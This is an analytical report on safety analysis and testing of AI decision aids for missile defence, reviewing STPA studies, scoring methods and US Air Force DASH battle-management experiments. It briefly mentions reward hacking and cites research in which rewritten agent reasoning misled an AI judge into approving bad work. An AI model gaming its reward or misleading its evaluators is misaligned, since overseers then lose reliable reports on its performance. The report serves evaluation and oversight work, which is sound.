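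The label also affects the remedies. Analysts who treat the recommendation as a command write requirements for the aid's choice, while those who treat it as information look at what the officer sees, which might lead designers to show B next to A with both kill probabilities.

When a system fires unless someone stops it, its output is clearly a command. The officer's order to stop then needs its own table, since stopping a good shot can be as dangerous as failing to stop a bad one. A system that switches between the two arrangements, as planned for Golden Dome, needs both analyses and a third for the switch.

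### Uses in missile defence

The US Missile Defense Agency used a method based on STPA to assess the Ballistic Missile Defense System, which combined radars, warships and ground-based interceptors from separate programmes. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) explains the method with a fictional interceptor system. The hazard is an inadvertent launch, and the command is "fire enable", which lets a launch station accept instructions to fire.

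They found two ways the system could send this command wrongly without any part being broken. First, operators could switch off every setting that removes old tracks, so the system would still count a track as active after the threat had gone. If someone then entered "weapons free" by mistake, the system would enable firing with nothing to shoot at. Second, when a launch station switched from a simulator to live interceptors, the fire control computer might not register the switch for a short time and could send a test command to the live station.

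The example also shows that STPA's findings depend on which hazards the analysts choose. Pereira and colleagues concluded that a missing "fire enable" command would not contribute to an inadvertent launch, though it might affect the mission. For a defender under attack, a missing command could let a missile through. An analysis limited to inadvertent launches would therefore miss many response errors, including every wrong decision to hold fire.

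Pereira and colleagues report that the real assessment gave managers a sound basis for deciding which risks to accept. They worked for the agency and a safety engineering company, and published no specific findings about the real system.

In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) analyzed the Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado aircraft in March 2003, which began with an identification error. McCarthy used CAST, a related method for investigating accidents after they happen.

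McCarthy traced the causes through seven parts of the organisation, from the two crews to the combined headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery had no data link to its battalion. It also lacked one of the two sets of codes then in use for recognising friendly aircraft. The aircraft probably had a faulty transponder, but its crew received no warning.

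Some of the causes concern the response. Commanders let the battery operate without the data link because it had to protect ground troops. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they were trained to react quickly. They had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry concluded that the system might have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

McCarthy recommended reviewing when a battery may operate alone and training crews to check the system's classifications. Both are sensible, but the thesis is weak evidence that CAST finds more than an ordinary inquiry does. McCarthy worked from the published British and American investigations, which had already identified most of the same problems.

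### Human-machine teams

STPA-Coordination, a recent extension of STPA, covers teams in which people and machines share decisions. It adds checks on, for example, who has authority and whether team members can predict each other's actions. Pennington (2024), in *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy*, applied it to AI-controlled aircraft flying alongside human pilots in air combat. The analysis produced 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which led to 83 design considerations. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025) published work on STPA-Coordination in the journal *Safety Science*, under the title *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*.

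*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applied the extension to a Norwegian course for drone operators. The five-day course included classroom teaching, simulation and live flights with up to three reconnaissance drones. The researchers looked for coordination failures in voice recordings, system messages and observers' notes.

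Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, especially when switching roles, and this delayed some tasks. This confusion suggests that an aid's screen should make clear whether the officer is seeing a recommendation or an action the system will take by itself. Frequent alerts sometimes overwhelmed the operators. They were also unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether the drones would continue a task.

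Stensrud and colleagues proposed clearer displays and more realistic training. They did not compare crews with and without these changes, so the study does not show whether the analysis made operations safer. The study also involved surveillance drones, and nobody had to choose an interceptor.

### Comparison with older methods

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the same causes of accidents and many more, at much lower cost. However, they are leading developers of the method, and their handbook gives few details of those comparisons.

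*An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems* (Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi, 2026) is a more recent but less clear-cut comparison. It examines an aircraft system that warns pilots of a stall and can push the nose down to prevent one. Functional hazard analysis identified eight failure conditions. Fault tree analysis produced 12 minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that cause a chosen failure. STPA identified 31 unsafe control actions, including nine critical hazards that the researchers say the other methods missed.

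STPA counts unsafe commands and functional hazard analysis counts failure conditions, so the total of 31 does not show that STPA was about four times as good. One failure condition, such as losing the stall warning, can result from many unsafe commands. Three of the 31 entries also repeat the command, type and hazard of other entries.

The figure of nine is also hard to check, because Nanda and colleagues list all 31 unsafe control actions without marking the nine. They describe two hazards as found only by STPA. One is a delay in pushing the nose down when sensor data drop out, a plausible example of a timing problem that the other methods could miss. The other is an error in the measured angle of the wing to the airflow, with no warning to the pilots, during extreme manoeuvres. But their summary of the functional hazard analysis already lists an unannounced error in this angle as catastrophic,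 so only the link to extreme manoeuvres appears to be new.

The study is also weak evidence about bad recommendations. Only two of the 31 entries belong to the "given when harmful" type, which would include recommending the wrong interceptor. Both concern errors in measured angles, not a badly chosen action.

Nanda and colleagues report that STPA required the most modelling and still missed some items that the older methods found. Two were unique to functional hazard analysis and three to fault tree analysis. They recommend using all three methods: functional hazard analysis to rate severity, fault trees to estimate probabilities and STPA to find unsafe commands. That seems sensible for a decision aid too, provided the analysts do not invent probabilities for its recommendations.

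### Objections and replies

STPA does not estimate how likely an unsafe command is. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, in which analysts list an unsafe command even if a safeguard would normally prevent harm. This makes it harder to decide what to fix first. A team with 290 scenarios and enough money to deal with 20 can rank them by the severity of the losses, but many scenarios may lead to the same loss.

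Supporters of STPA can reply that probabilities for new software are often guesses. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021) proposes a compromise in which a risk matrix keeps severity but replaces probability with the effectiveness of the measures against each problem. It distinguishes measures that reduce a risk through design, measures that detect a problem and respond to it, and measures that rely on training and procedures. Gregorian and Yoo tried the matrix on a future military helicopter and offer it as an alternative to the one in MIL-STD-882E.

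For the warship, preventing the aid from recommending A when B is available would probably rate better than a warning on the screen, and a warning better than training. These ratings help compare remedies, but they don't account for how often a fault occurs. Two equally severe faults with equally effective safeguards would get the same rating even if one occurred every day and the other once in ten years, although the daily fault is much more likely to get past its safeguard. The rating for a warning also depends on a judgement about whether the officer has time to act on it.

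Another objection is that the results depend on who does the analysis. Mutuel, who works in the Army's aviation and missile safety office, writes in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* that success depends partly on choosing the right team, with members from several disciplines and a trained facilitator. The briefing reports that STPA revealed missing connections in a planned group of helicopters and drones, but it describes this kind of analysis as "not a complete solution" for AI systems.

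Pereira and colleagues reply that STPA gives analysts more guidance than a fault tree, because they can work through a list of every command and stop at the end. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) also proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, intended to make the results more consistent. Two teams could test this by analysing the same aid separately and comparing their lists.

The analysis takes substantial effort, though analysts can limit it by starting with broad commands. "Recommend interceptor type X against track T" covers every interceptor and every threat, so a ship with five interceptor types facing 20 missiles does not need 100 tables. Analysts must still consider many contexts, because a recommendation that is otherwise safe may be unsafe when another ship is firing at the same missile.

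Learned decision rules are the hardest problem for STPA, because analysts cannot read a neural network as they would an ordinary program. They can still list the network's unsafe recommendations and set limits on its output without knowing how it works. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a neural network paired with run time assurance, in which a separate monitor can override unsafe commands.

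Such a monitor can block a bad recommendation without revealing its cause. The cause is especially hard to find if one network takes in raw radar data and directly recommends an interceptor, because the network may have no separate process model for an analyst to inspect and no identity label for a tester to correct. Designers could avoid this problem by using one model to identify the threat and another to choose the response, which would make a fixed-identification test possible.

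## How can a recommended response be scored?

Testers often score identification by precision, the share of reported threats that are real, and recall, which is another name for the hit rate.

Testers cannot reliably score a recommended response against a single correct answer. A ship that has two identical interceptors and faces two identical missiles has two equally good plans, because either interceptor can go to either missile. If testers mark only one plan as correct, an aid that picks the other gets no credit. Often nobody knows which plan is best. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, notes a similar difficulty with models that learn by trial and error. Testers can judge such a model's individual choices only at the end of the task, by whether it reached its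 goal.

Precision and recall also don't measure how serious each mistake is. Suppose one aid gives a valid recommendation 97% of the time and loses 100 points for each failure. It loses an average of 3 points per recommendation. A second aid gives a valid recommendation only 90% of the time but loses 10 points for each failure, so it loses an average of 1 point. The second aid is better, and the first would have to give a valid recommendation 99% of the time to match it.

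### The fixed-identification test

For the warship, a fixed-identification test, which isolates response errors, could work like this:

1. Testers write a set of simulated attacks. For each one, they record what every object is, which weapons are ready, what the rules of engagement allow and what intelligence the crew has.
2. They bypass the aid's identification software and enter the true identity of every object. They hold back anything that nobody could know at the time.
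3. They record the recommendation and how long it took.
4. They calculate the expected loss from the recommended plan, either with a formula or by simulating the attack many times.
5. They do the same for a reference plan, which is the best feasible plan they can find using the same information.
6. They subtract the second figure from the first.

The counterpart test uses the same attacks with the identification software switched on. Testers feed the software recorded or simulated radar data with noise, false echoes and dropped tracks, and keep everything else the same.

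Suppose the average expected loss is 20 points for the reference plans, 26 for the aid when it has the true identities, and 35 when it works from the radar data. The aid's total excess loss is then 15 points, with 6 from response errors and 9 from identification errors. A perfect classifier would remove only the 9 points.

Testers should also compare the two runs attack by attack, because an average over all the attacks would hide cases where the aid does better with the radar data than with the true identities. In those cases, two errors have probably cancelled out, as in the earlier example of a missile mistaken for a drone.

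Testers can catch response errors that arise only under uncertainty by doing a third run, in which they enter the probabilities that the evidence supports instead of the true identities.

### Measures and their gaps

No single number covers everything that matters about a response.

| Measure | What testers record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | The share of plans that the ship could carry out in time | A feasible plan may be much worse than another. |
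| Expert-judged validity | The share of plans that experienced officers accept | Officers may disagree, and a rejected plan may be slightly or disastrously bad. |
| Excess loss | The plan's expected loss minus that of the reference plan | The reference plan, or the values behind both plans, may be wrong. |
| Threats that get through | The number that reach a defended asset | The count ignores luck, the value of each asset and the interceptors used. |
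| Stock left | The interceptors remaining after the attack | An aid that never fires gets the best score. |
| Time to a usable answer | The seconds until the officer has a plan fit to approve | A fast plan may be a poor one. |
| Breaches of the rules of engagement | The number of plans that break a rule | A permitted plan may still be disproportionate. |
| Stability | The change in expected loss after an irrelevant change to the input | A consistently bad aid is perfectly stable. |

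The time to a usable answer includes any time the officer spends correcting the aid's plan. If an aid answers in two seconds but the officer needs another 15 to correct an infeasible plan, the total is 17 seconds.

To measure stability, testers change something that should make no difference, such as the track numbers, the order of the list or the units of distance. They should compare expected losses rather than the plans themselves, since an aid may switch harmlessly between two equally good plans. They should also run the same input more than once. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes two staffs who give the same problem to the same planning system and get different options, though neither staff has made a mistake. Testers who examine each plan separately would not see how widely the plans vary.

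An average can hide a rare but very bad result. If nine runs produce plans with an expected loss of 20 points and the tenth produces one with an expected loss of 80, the average is 26. DoD therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Because small changes in input can cause a trained model to fail suddenly, evenly spaced test cases may miss the worst failures. Testers can instead search for failures, using the result of each test to choose the next.

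A plan can also fail because of something it omits. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the stage at which a military staff defines its problem before developing courses of action. Experts wrote ten fictional crises and 1,257 pass-or-fail items. A brief earns 2, 5 or 9 points for each desirable item it includes, depending on the item's importance, and loses 5 or 9 for each specified mistake. The total is divided by the points available, so a brief that earns 60 points out of 100 but makes one critical, 9-point mistake scores 0.51.

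The best model got 62% of the items right. About 60% of the models' failures to earn points were outright omissions, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes but ranked only fifth for covering what the experts wanted. The benchmark does not test the choice of a response, but testers could use the same method to score a recommended response, for example by checking whether the plan keeps an interceptor for a predicted second wave.

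### Counting options and tests

Some aids offer several options at once. If an aid offers ten and each has a 70% chance of being valid, three will be invalid on average. At least one will almost certainly be valid, so a tester who scores only the best option will find the aid nearly perfect. The officer still has to identify the invalid options, perhaps in a few seconds. Testers should score all ten, or only the aid's top-ranked option if that is all officers will see.

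Choosing the best of several attempts can also distort a comparison between methods. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) compares a method that produces one random plan with another that produces eight and keeps the one with the highest quality score. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A single plan would average 50 and the best of eight about 89, even if both methods were equally good at writing plans. Keeping the highest-scoring plan is an improvement only if the score reflects how the plan would do in battle. To check that, testers need to grade the chosen plan with a separate measure.

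A small test can also make an aid look safer than it is. Suppose an aid has no failures in 20 independent problems. If its true failure rate were 14%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.86^20, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, testers can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 14%. If each failure loses 100 points, the aid could still lose an average of 14 points per problem. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 independent problems without a failure.

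Twenty plans for the same problem are not 20 independent tests. An aid with the wrong kill probability for one type of missile could still write any number of good plans for an attack without that missile. Richard and colleagues warn that treating related results as independent understates the uncertainty.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues allow for this by basing their margins of error on the ten crises rather than the 1,020 briefs in their main comparison and its variations. The margins are about 0.08 either way, and the 16 main models score from 0.30 to 0.57, so the test cannot separate models with similar scores. The 50 scenarios in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* come from ten starting points and five templates, so they probably provide less evidence than 50 unrelated problems would.

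### Where the reference answer comes from

Testers can get a reference answer from a simulation, a panel of experts or a live exercise.

Simulation is the only practical way to compare many plans for the same attack, but the results depend on its input data. If testers use the same wrong kill probability as the aid, they may calculate an excess loss of zero for a bad plan. They need their own data, preferably from firing trials.

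Data are hardest to get for the parts of a battle that depend on people. CSET says that information about combat is scarce, which limits how well any system can predict the outcome of a fight. According to DoD, a simulation can also misrepresent how a system behaves if it gets the timing of sensor data wrong, and it may miss important failures if it does not run the system's actual software.

Experts can judge things that a simulation leaves out, but they often disagree. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes a blind test of CADET, an older US Army planning tool. Nine officers graded plans for five brigade attacks. Staff officers had written some of the plans, and CADET had produced others, which a retired officer lightly edited. The researchers disguised half the plans from each source to look as if they came from the other.

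On a scale of 1 to 10, the human plans averaged 4.4 and the CADET plans 4.2. The standard deviation was about 2, and the officers sometimes disagreed sharply about the same plan. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, including editing, compared with an estimated 16 for a human plan. The time saving is clear, but the evidence of equal quality is weaker. With only 36 gradings, four from each officer, and so much variation, a real difference of one point could easily have gone unnoticed.

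Asking more specific questions helps only partly. In the MA-Bench study, four qualified military planners each made the same 190 yes-or-no judgements about whether a brief met a written requirement. They split two against two on 26 of them. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. Judging whether a whole plan is good is probably even harder.

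AI can do some of the grading. When most planners agreed on a judgement about the MA-Bench briefs, the language model that graded the briefs matched them 78% of the time. It matched them only 64% of the time on the most harmful mistakes, partly because a "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present, which confused the graders. Richard and colleagues consider AI judges better suited to exploring results and deciding what people should check than to certifying a system. They cite research in which rewriting an AI agent's reasoning, without changing its actions, made an AI judge much more likely to approve bad work.

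Live exercises test real crews and equipment, including delays and misunderstandings that a simulation may omit. But each attack happens only once, so testers see only the result of the chosen response, and a poor plan may succeed by luck. Live firing is also expensive and can be dangerous, as the *El Paso* accident showed. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, concludes that testing every combat scenario live is not feasible and that testers must check simulations against physical tests.

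Testers can combine the three sources by comparing thousands of plans in simulation, asking experts to look for missing factors, and using live exercises to check the assumptions that most affect the ranking.

### RAID: scoring the outcome of a battle

Testers can score recommendations by their results, as an early US programme shows. Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) was software that predicted enemy moves in city fighting and recommended responses. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran with RAID in 2005.

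The experiments used pairs of simulated battles with the same mission and starting positions. In each pair, the same commander fought once with RAID and once with a staff of four experienced people, several days apart. Five people controlled the enemy forces without being told whether the commander was using RAID or the staff. Commanders using RAID had to follow its general recommendations, so the results reflected the software's advice more than their own ideas.

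Both sides had complete and accurate information about the location, strength and movement of all forces. This made the experiments similar to a fixed-identification test, although the software still had to predict what the enemy would do. The next phase was to cut the initial information to about 25%, which would have been closer to a test with sensor errors.

The score combined progress towards the objective, enemy losses, and the avoidance of friendly and civilian casualties. The researchers adjusted the weights for each type of mission, and military experts reviewed them. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, RAID averaged 75.5 points and the human staff 72.3. The statistical significance of this difference was 81%, below the usual standard of 95%. Over both experiments, RAID won 11 of 18 pairs. If each side were equally likely to win a pair, RAID would win at least 11 of 18 about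 24% of the time, so this is weak evidence that RAID was better.

The choice of weights can also determine which plan ranks first. Suppose one plan scores 90 for speed and 60 for safety, and another scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, the first plan ranks higher, with 75 to the second's 72.5. If speed counts for 40% and safety for 60%, the second ranks higher, with 73 to the first's 72. Testers should therefore set the weights before they see the results and report whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking.

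In one of RAID's component tasks, predicting enemy positions, the human staff's predictions were on average about twice as far off as RAID's, yet the difference in the battle scores was small. CNAS (2025) similarly warns that technical measures of one part of a system may not match the system's performance in operations. The RAID scores also compare the software with a human staff rather than with the best available plan, so they do not show how large its response errors were.

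### Official guidance in 2026

US guidance on testing AI is most detailed for systems that identify things. In its manual on operational testing, DoD (2024) requires test plans to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and to explain how testers will develop further measures for each mission. Testers must also record response times, assess the consequences of errors and use some test data that the developers have never seen. All of these requirements would be useful for testing a decision aid.

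However, the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many learned policies, or to generative AI, which includes language models. DoD plans to extend it to both when test procedures for them mature. The 2025 guidebook covers reinforcement learning briefly and describes generative AI testing as "still in its infancy". The guidebook treats optimisers that follow human-written rules as ordinary software. These are the three engines behind current decision aids, so none of them has detailed guidance on how to score a response.

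The guidebook's advice on reinforcement learning is also incomplete. It treats the reward as the natural measure of performance, because any better measure would make a better reward. But the aid in an earlier example, which earned a point for each object shot down, would score well on its reward while ignoring a dangerous missile. The guidebook tells testers to look for "reward hacking", in which a model earns its reward in an unintended way, but to find it they need a separate measure, such as the expected damage to the ship.

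DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul its test policy, guidance and manuals. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported that Pentagon officials planned that month to revise weapon-testing policies by the end of the year. The Defense Innovation Unit has also asked companies for software that can continuously test AI models, including models that act as agents or work with people, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*.

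New guidance will also have to state how long a score remains valid. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods assume a stable system. An aid that retains information from earlier operations can change its recommendations without a software update, so they propose setting conditions under which test evidence expires. For units that use decision aids, CSET recommends regular certification and sharing performance data with the people who do continuous testing.

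## How often were AI recommendations unusable in Air Force trials?

Some of the few public figures on bad AI recommendations come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of US Air Force experiments. AI tools and human crews worked on the same kinds of simulated battle management problems. Most tasks involved striking targets or moving forces, with some defence, so the results are only indirect evidence about responding to an incoming missile. In one experiment, 3% of the best tool's plans were invalid, and in another, about 30% of one tool's recommendations were invalid. The Air Force has not published these rates for the other tools.

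Each DASH experiment tests one decision from the Transformational Model, an Air Force scheme that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) describes three of the 13 as a sequence in which a crew decides what to do about an object, picks a weapon, then builds a full plan around that choice. The first three experiments tested these decisions in that order.

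| Experiment | Decision | Published results on quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | What to do about an object | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use against a target | Error rates similar to human ones; about 70% of one tool's recommendations valid |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | The full COA | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, against 48% of the crews' plans |
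| MASH, May 2026 | All three decisions in sequence | No figures |
| DASH, July 2026 | Where to place forces and how to supply them | No figures |

The crews first work through a simulated battle with their usual tools, which gives the Air Force a baseline. Software companies watch, spend up to two weeks writing a tool, and then test it with the crews in further simulations, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025). The crews have had more practice by the time they use the finished tools, so some of the improvement may come from experience.

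The DASH-1 results show how hard it is to interpret a claim that machines and people make similar errors. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official press release, reports that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions as the crews alone. If "similar" means the same error rate, the tools also produced three times as many invalid solutions. For example, if a crew gave seven valid solutions and three invalid ones, a tool would give 21 valid and nine invalid, and the crew would have to reject the invalid ones.

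### DASH-2: choosing a weapon

DASH-2 came closest to testing the response separately from identification. The tools had to find the best available weapon to destroy a target that someone had already identified, so a bad choice would usually be a response error. The weapons included THAAD batteries and Navy destroyers, but the basic scenario involved aircraft entering enemy territory to drop bombs or shoot things down, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

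Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the series, told reporters that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the crew took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) described this as about 400 times faster. That figure multiplies the difference in time, about 120 times, by the difference in the number of plans, about 3.3 times. A crew that needs only one good plan would therefore get its options about 120 times sooner.

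Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure, saying the machines made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster". At that rate, 16 minutes would shrink to one minute, not eight seconds. The two officers may have been describing different tools or different parts of the process.

Neither figure clearly includes the time a crew needs to check the plans. If an officer takes 30 seconds to check each one, checking all ten takes five minutes, and the whole process is only about three times faster than the crew's 16 minutes. The gain is much larger if the officer can stop at the first good plan.

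Some of the AI plans would not have worked. General Claude told reporters that they "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that picks an infrared-guided weapon without taking account of cloudy weather. Such a weapon homes in on heat, which cloud can hide, so the attack could fail even if the target, aircraft and weapon were all real and correctly identified.

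The Pentagon's own account is more favorable. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as the human crews. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. A single adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

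These results are compatible with Claude's remarks, because the crews may also have written unworkable plans. But the error rate matters more when tools produce so many solutions. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is an average of 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of those 300 would be invalid, and even at 90% validity, 30 would be. The Air Force has not said whether the tool with 70% validity was one of the two that produced the 6,000 solutions.

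A crew could not check 300 options during a battle. The tools ranked their recommendations, so a crew would probably look only at the first few. A tool with 30 bad options could therefore be more dangerous than one with 90, if the 30 were often at the top of the list and the 90 were all near the bottom. The Air Force has not published how often the top recommendation was bad.

The improvement from 70% to over 90% also means that at least two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations had a single cause. The developer could remove most of the errors with one change, but until then the same fault could make the recommendation invalid in every similar battle. The higher figure is only an estimate of the change's effect, and testers would need to run the corrected tool on new problems to confirm it.

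### Was the weather error the tool's fault?

Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who then commanded the squadron that hosts the experiments, told DefenseScoop that some decisions were inaccurate because the Air Force had not given the algorithm weather variables. Finney said that people would automatically consider the weather, but an algorithm needs training to do so.

A recommendation made without weather data is still a response error if the crew knew about the clouds and had a better weapon available. To prevent this error, the tool needs both weather data and a rule about which weapons work in cloud, since the data would not help without the rule.

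Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools also sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message, which suggested that the Air Force could organise its data better. Missing a message about a target's type could lead a tool to misidentify the target, while missing a report that a weapon had run out could lead it to recommend that weapon even if it had identified everything correctly.

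Claude also blamed the two-week schedule, which was too short to build in all the necessary checks. That is a reasonable defence of an experimental tool, and it means the DASH-2 error rates may be a poor guide to those of software that a company has spent years developing.

### DASH-3: writing the whole plan

In DASH-3, six companies and a military team built tools that wrote full courses of action. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problems, which included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

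According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 3% of the best AI tool's plans were not "viable and tactically valid", compared with 52% of the crews' plans. The crews typically took about 19 minutes to write their plans.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the figures are simple percentages of plans, the tool produced at least 29 plans and the crews at least 21, the smallest numbers that give percentages rounding to 97 and 48. Even with so few plans, and allowing for the choice of the best of seven tools, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 1,000 experiments if every plan were an independent test. But plans for the same problem are not independent, and the Air Force has not published the number of problems.

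The test conditions are a better reason for caution. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, that the organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training. The crews had an hour to solve problems involving several military branches, although most had trained for air operations. One crew member was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Crews working on familiar problems might have done much better than 48%.

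Both the crews and the tools received about 20 pages of material beforehand, including spreadsheets that listed missiles, jammers and their chances of defeating particular targets. Under pressure, the crews forgot or misremembered some of it. The comparison therefore partly tested memory, where software has an advantage, though a smaller one when a crew already knows its weapons well.

Ohlund said the company behind the best tool had also "normalized all the data", adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written descriptions into a form its software could use. In a war, someone would have to repeat this work whenever the weapons, the intelligence or the orders changed. The 97% figure does not show how the tool would perform on unprepared data.

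The figures in the spreadsheets were unclassified stand-ins for real performance data. This made the test harder for crews used to the real numbers. It may also have made the test easier for the tools, because evaluators would not have penalized the tools for errors in the figures if they used the same spreadsheets.

The comparison is also between the best of the seven tools and the crews' overall performance. The other six may have done nearly as well as the best one, or worse than the crews. A buyer would want to know which, because the best tool in one experiment may not repeat that result in the next.

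According to Ohlund, none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is also only one of the 13 battle management decisions. A tool that got each decision right 97% of the time would get all 13 right only about 67% of the time (0.97^13), assuming its errors were independent and nobody corrected them.

The tools' speed is also hard to apply to missile defence. They produced plans in under a minute, which is fast for an airstrike, but the warship in the first example identifies the missile at second 20 and must launch by second 77 to have one attempt at interception. A plan that took a full minute would arrive at second 80, which is too late. A plan that took eight seconds, the time reported for DASH-2, would arrive at second 28. If the officer then took four seconds to approve it, the first interceptor would launch at second 32, in time for two attempts.

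### Weather and hallucinations in DASH-3

DASH-3 did not fully test whether the improved tools would still recommend infrared weapons in bad weather, the error seen in DASH-2. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include the weather, so people added effects such as closed airfields and delays by hand, a practice called white carding. A tool could avoid a closed airfield and still recommend a weapon that cannot find its target through cloud.

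Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus of the experiment, while Finney, in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, described it as a key focus. Finney also said the crew had to discuss and work around the weather, which suggests that it tested the people at least as much as the software.

Ohlund also said that the team "didn't observe hallucinations" in DASH-3. A hallucination usually means something that a language model has made up, such as a missile that does not exist, so his statement does not rule out bad plans. Choosing the infrared weapon in cloudy weather is a bad plan but not a hallucination in this sense, although The War Zone's headline used the word.

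Henley defines hallucinations more broadly, as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. Ohlund's claim is hard to reconcile with the results under that definition, because even the best tool produced some plans that were not both viable and valid. The claim makes sense only if Ohlund meant invented facts.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, said that some of the AI outputs were "about 80% solutions". This means that a plan was a good start but needed more work, not that 80% of the plans were right. It is unclear whether the evaluators counted such plans as valid. If they did, crews would still have had to finish some of the 97% before using them.

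### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force combined all three decisions in the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). In each simulation, three companies' tools worked in sequence, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

In Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could finish five or six in the same time. That is roughly ten minutes each. This is one participant's estimate, and the crew had also gained a week's practice. The laboratory's lead for the event reported a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of plans during the second week, but the release includes no figures for quality.

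In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that data analysis was still under way and described early trends only in speed and the potential for more viable options. Neither account includes an error rate.

Error rates matter more when tools work in sequence, because one tool's mistakes can carry over to the next. If three tools were each right 97% of the time, and their errors were independent and went uncorrected, the final plan would be right about 91% of the time. That would fall to about 34% if each tool were right 70% of the time, as one tool was in DASH-2.

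The sequence also makes it harder to tell where an error began. Henley says the first tool recommends actions a crew can take against a target, while Ohlund said it identifies and categorises objects. If it does both, a mistake in either task could lead to a bad final plan. Testers could distinguish the two kinds of mistake with a fixed-identification test, in which they correct the first tool's output. This should be fairly easy because the laboratory's software already controls what passes between the tools.

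The next DASH experiment dealt with placing and supplying forces. The Air Force Research Laboratory scheduled it for July 13–23 in *Call 02 DASH* (2026), its invitation for companies to take part. The tools had to find gaps in the available forces, weigh trade-offs and assess possible counter-moves. The Air Force announced the results on September 8, according to *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026).

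Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organisers of this experiment changed the rules of engagement while the simulation was running. This was a useful test of response errors, because a plan that the rules allowed a minute earlier could become forbidden even though the targets were the same. Software also measured the crews' decision process in each trial, with and without the companies' tools, but the Air Force's announcement does not include those measurements or any figures for speed, validity or errors.

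### What the Air Force would need to publish

The series shows that AI tools can make plausible-looking response errors, and that under some conditions they make far fewer bad plans than people do. It does not support a general error rate for AI recommendations, because the 3% and 30% figures come from different tools doing different tasks, and neither task was defence against an incoming missile.

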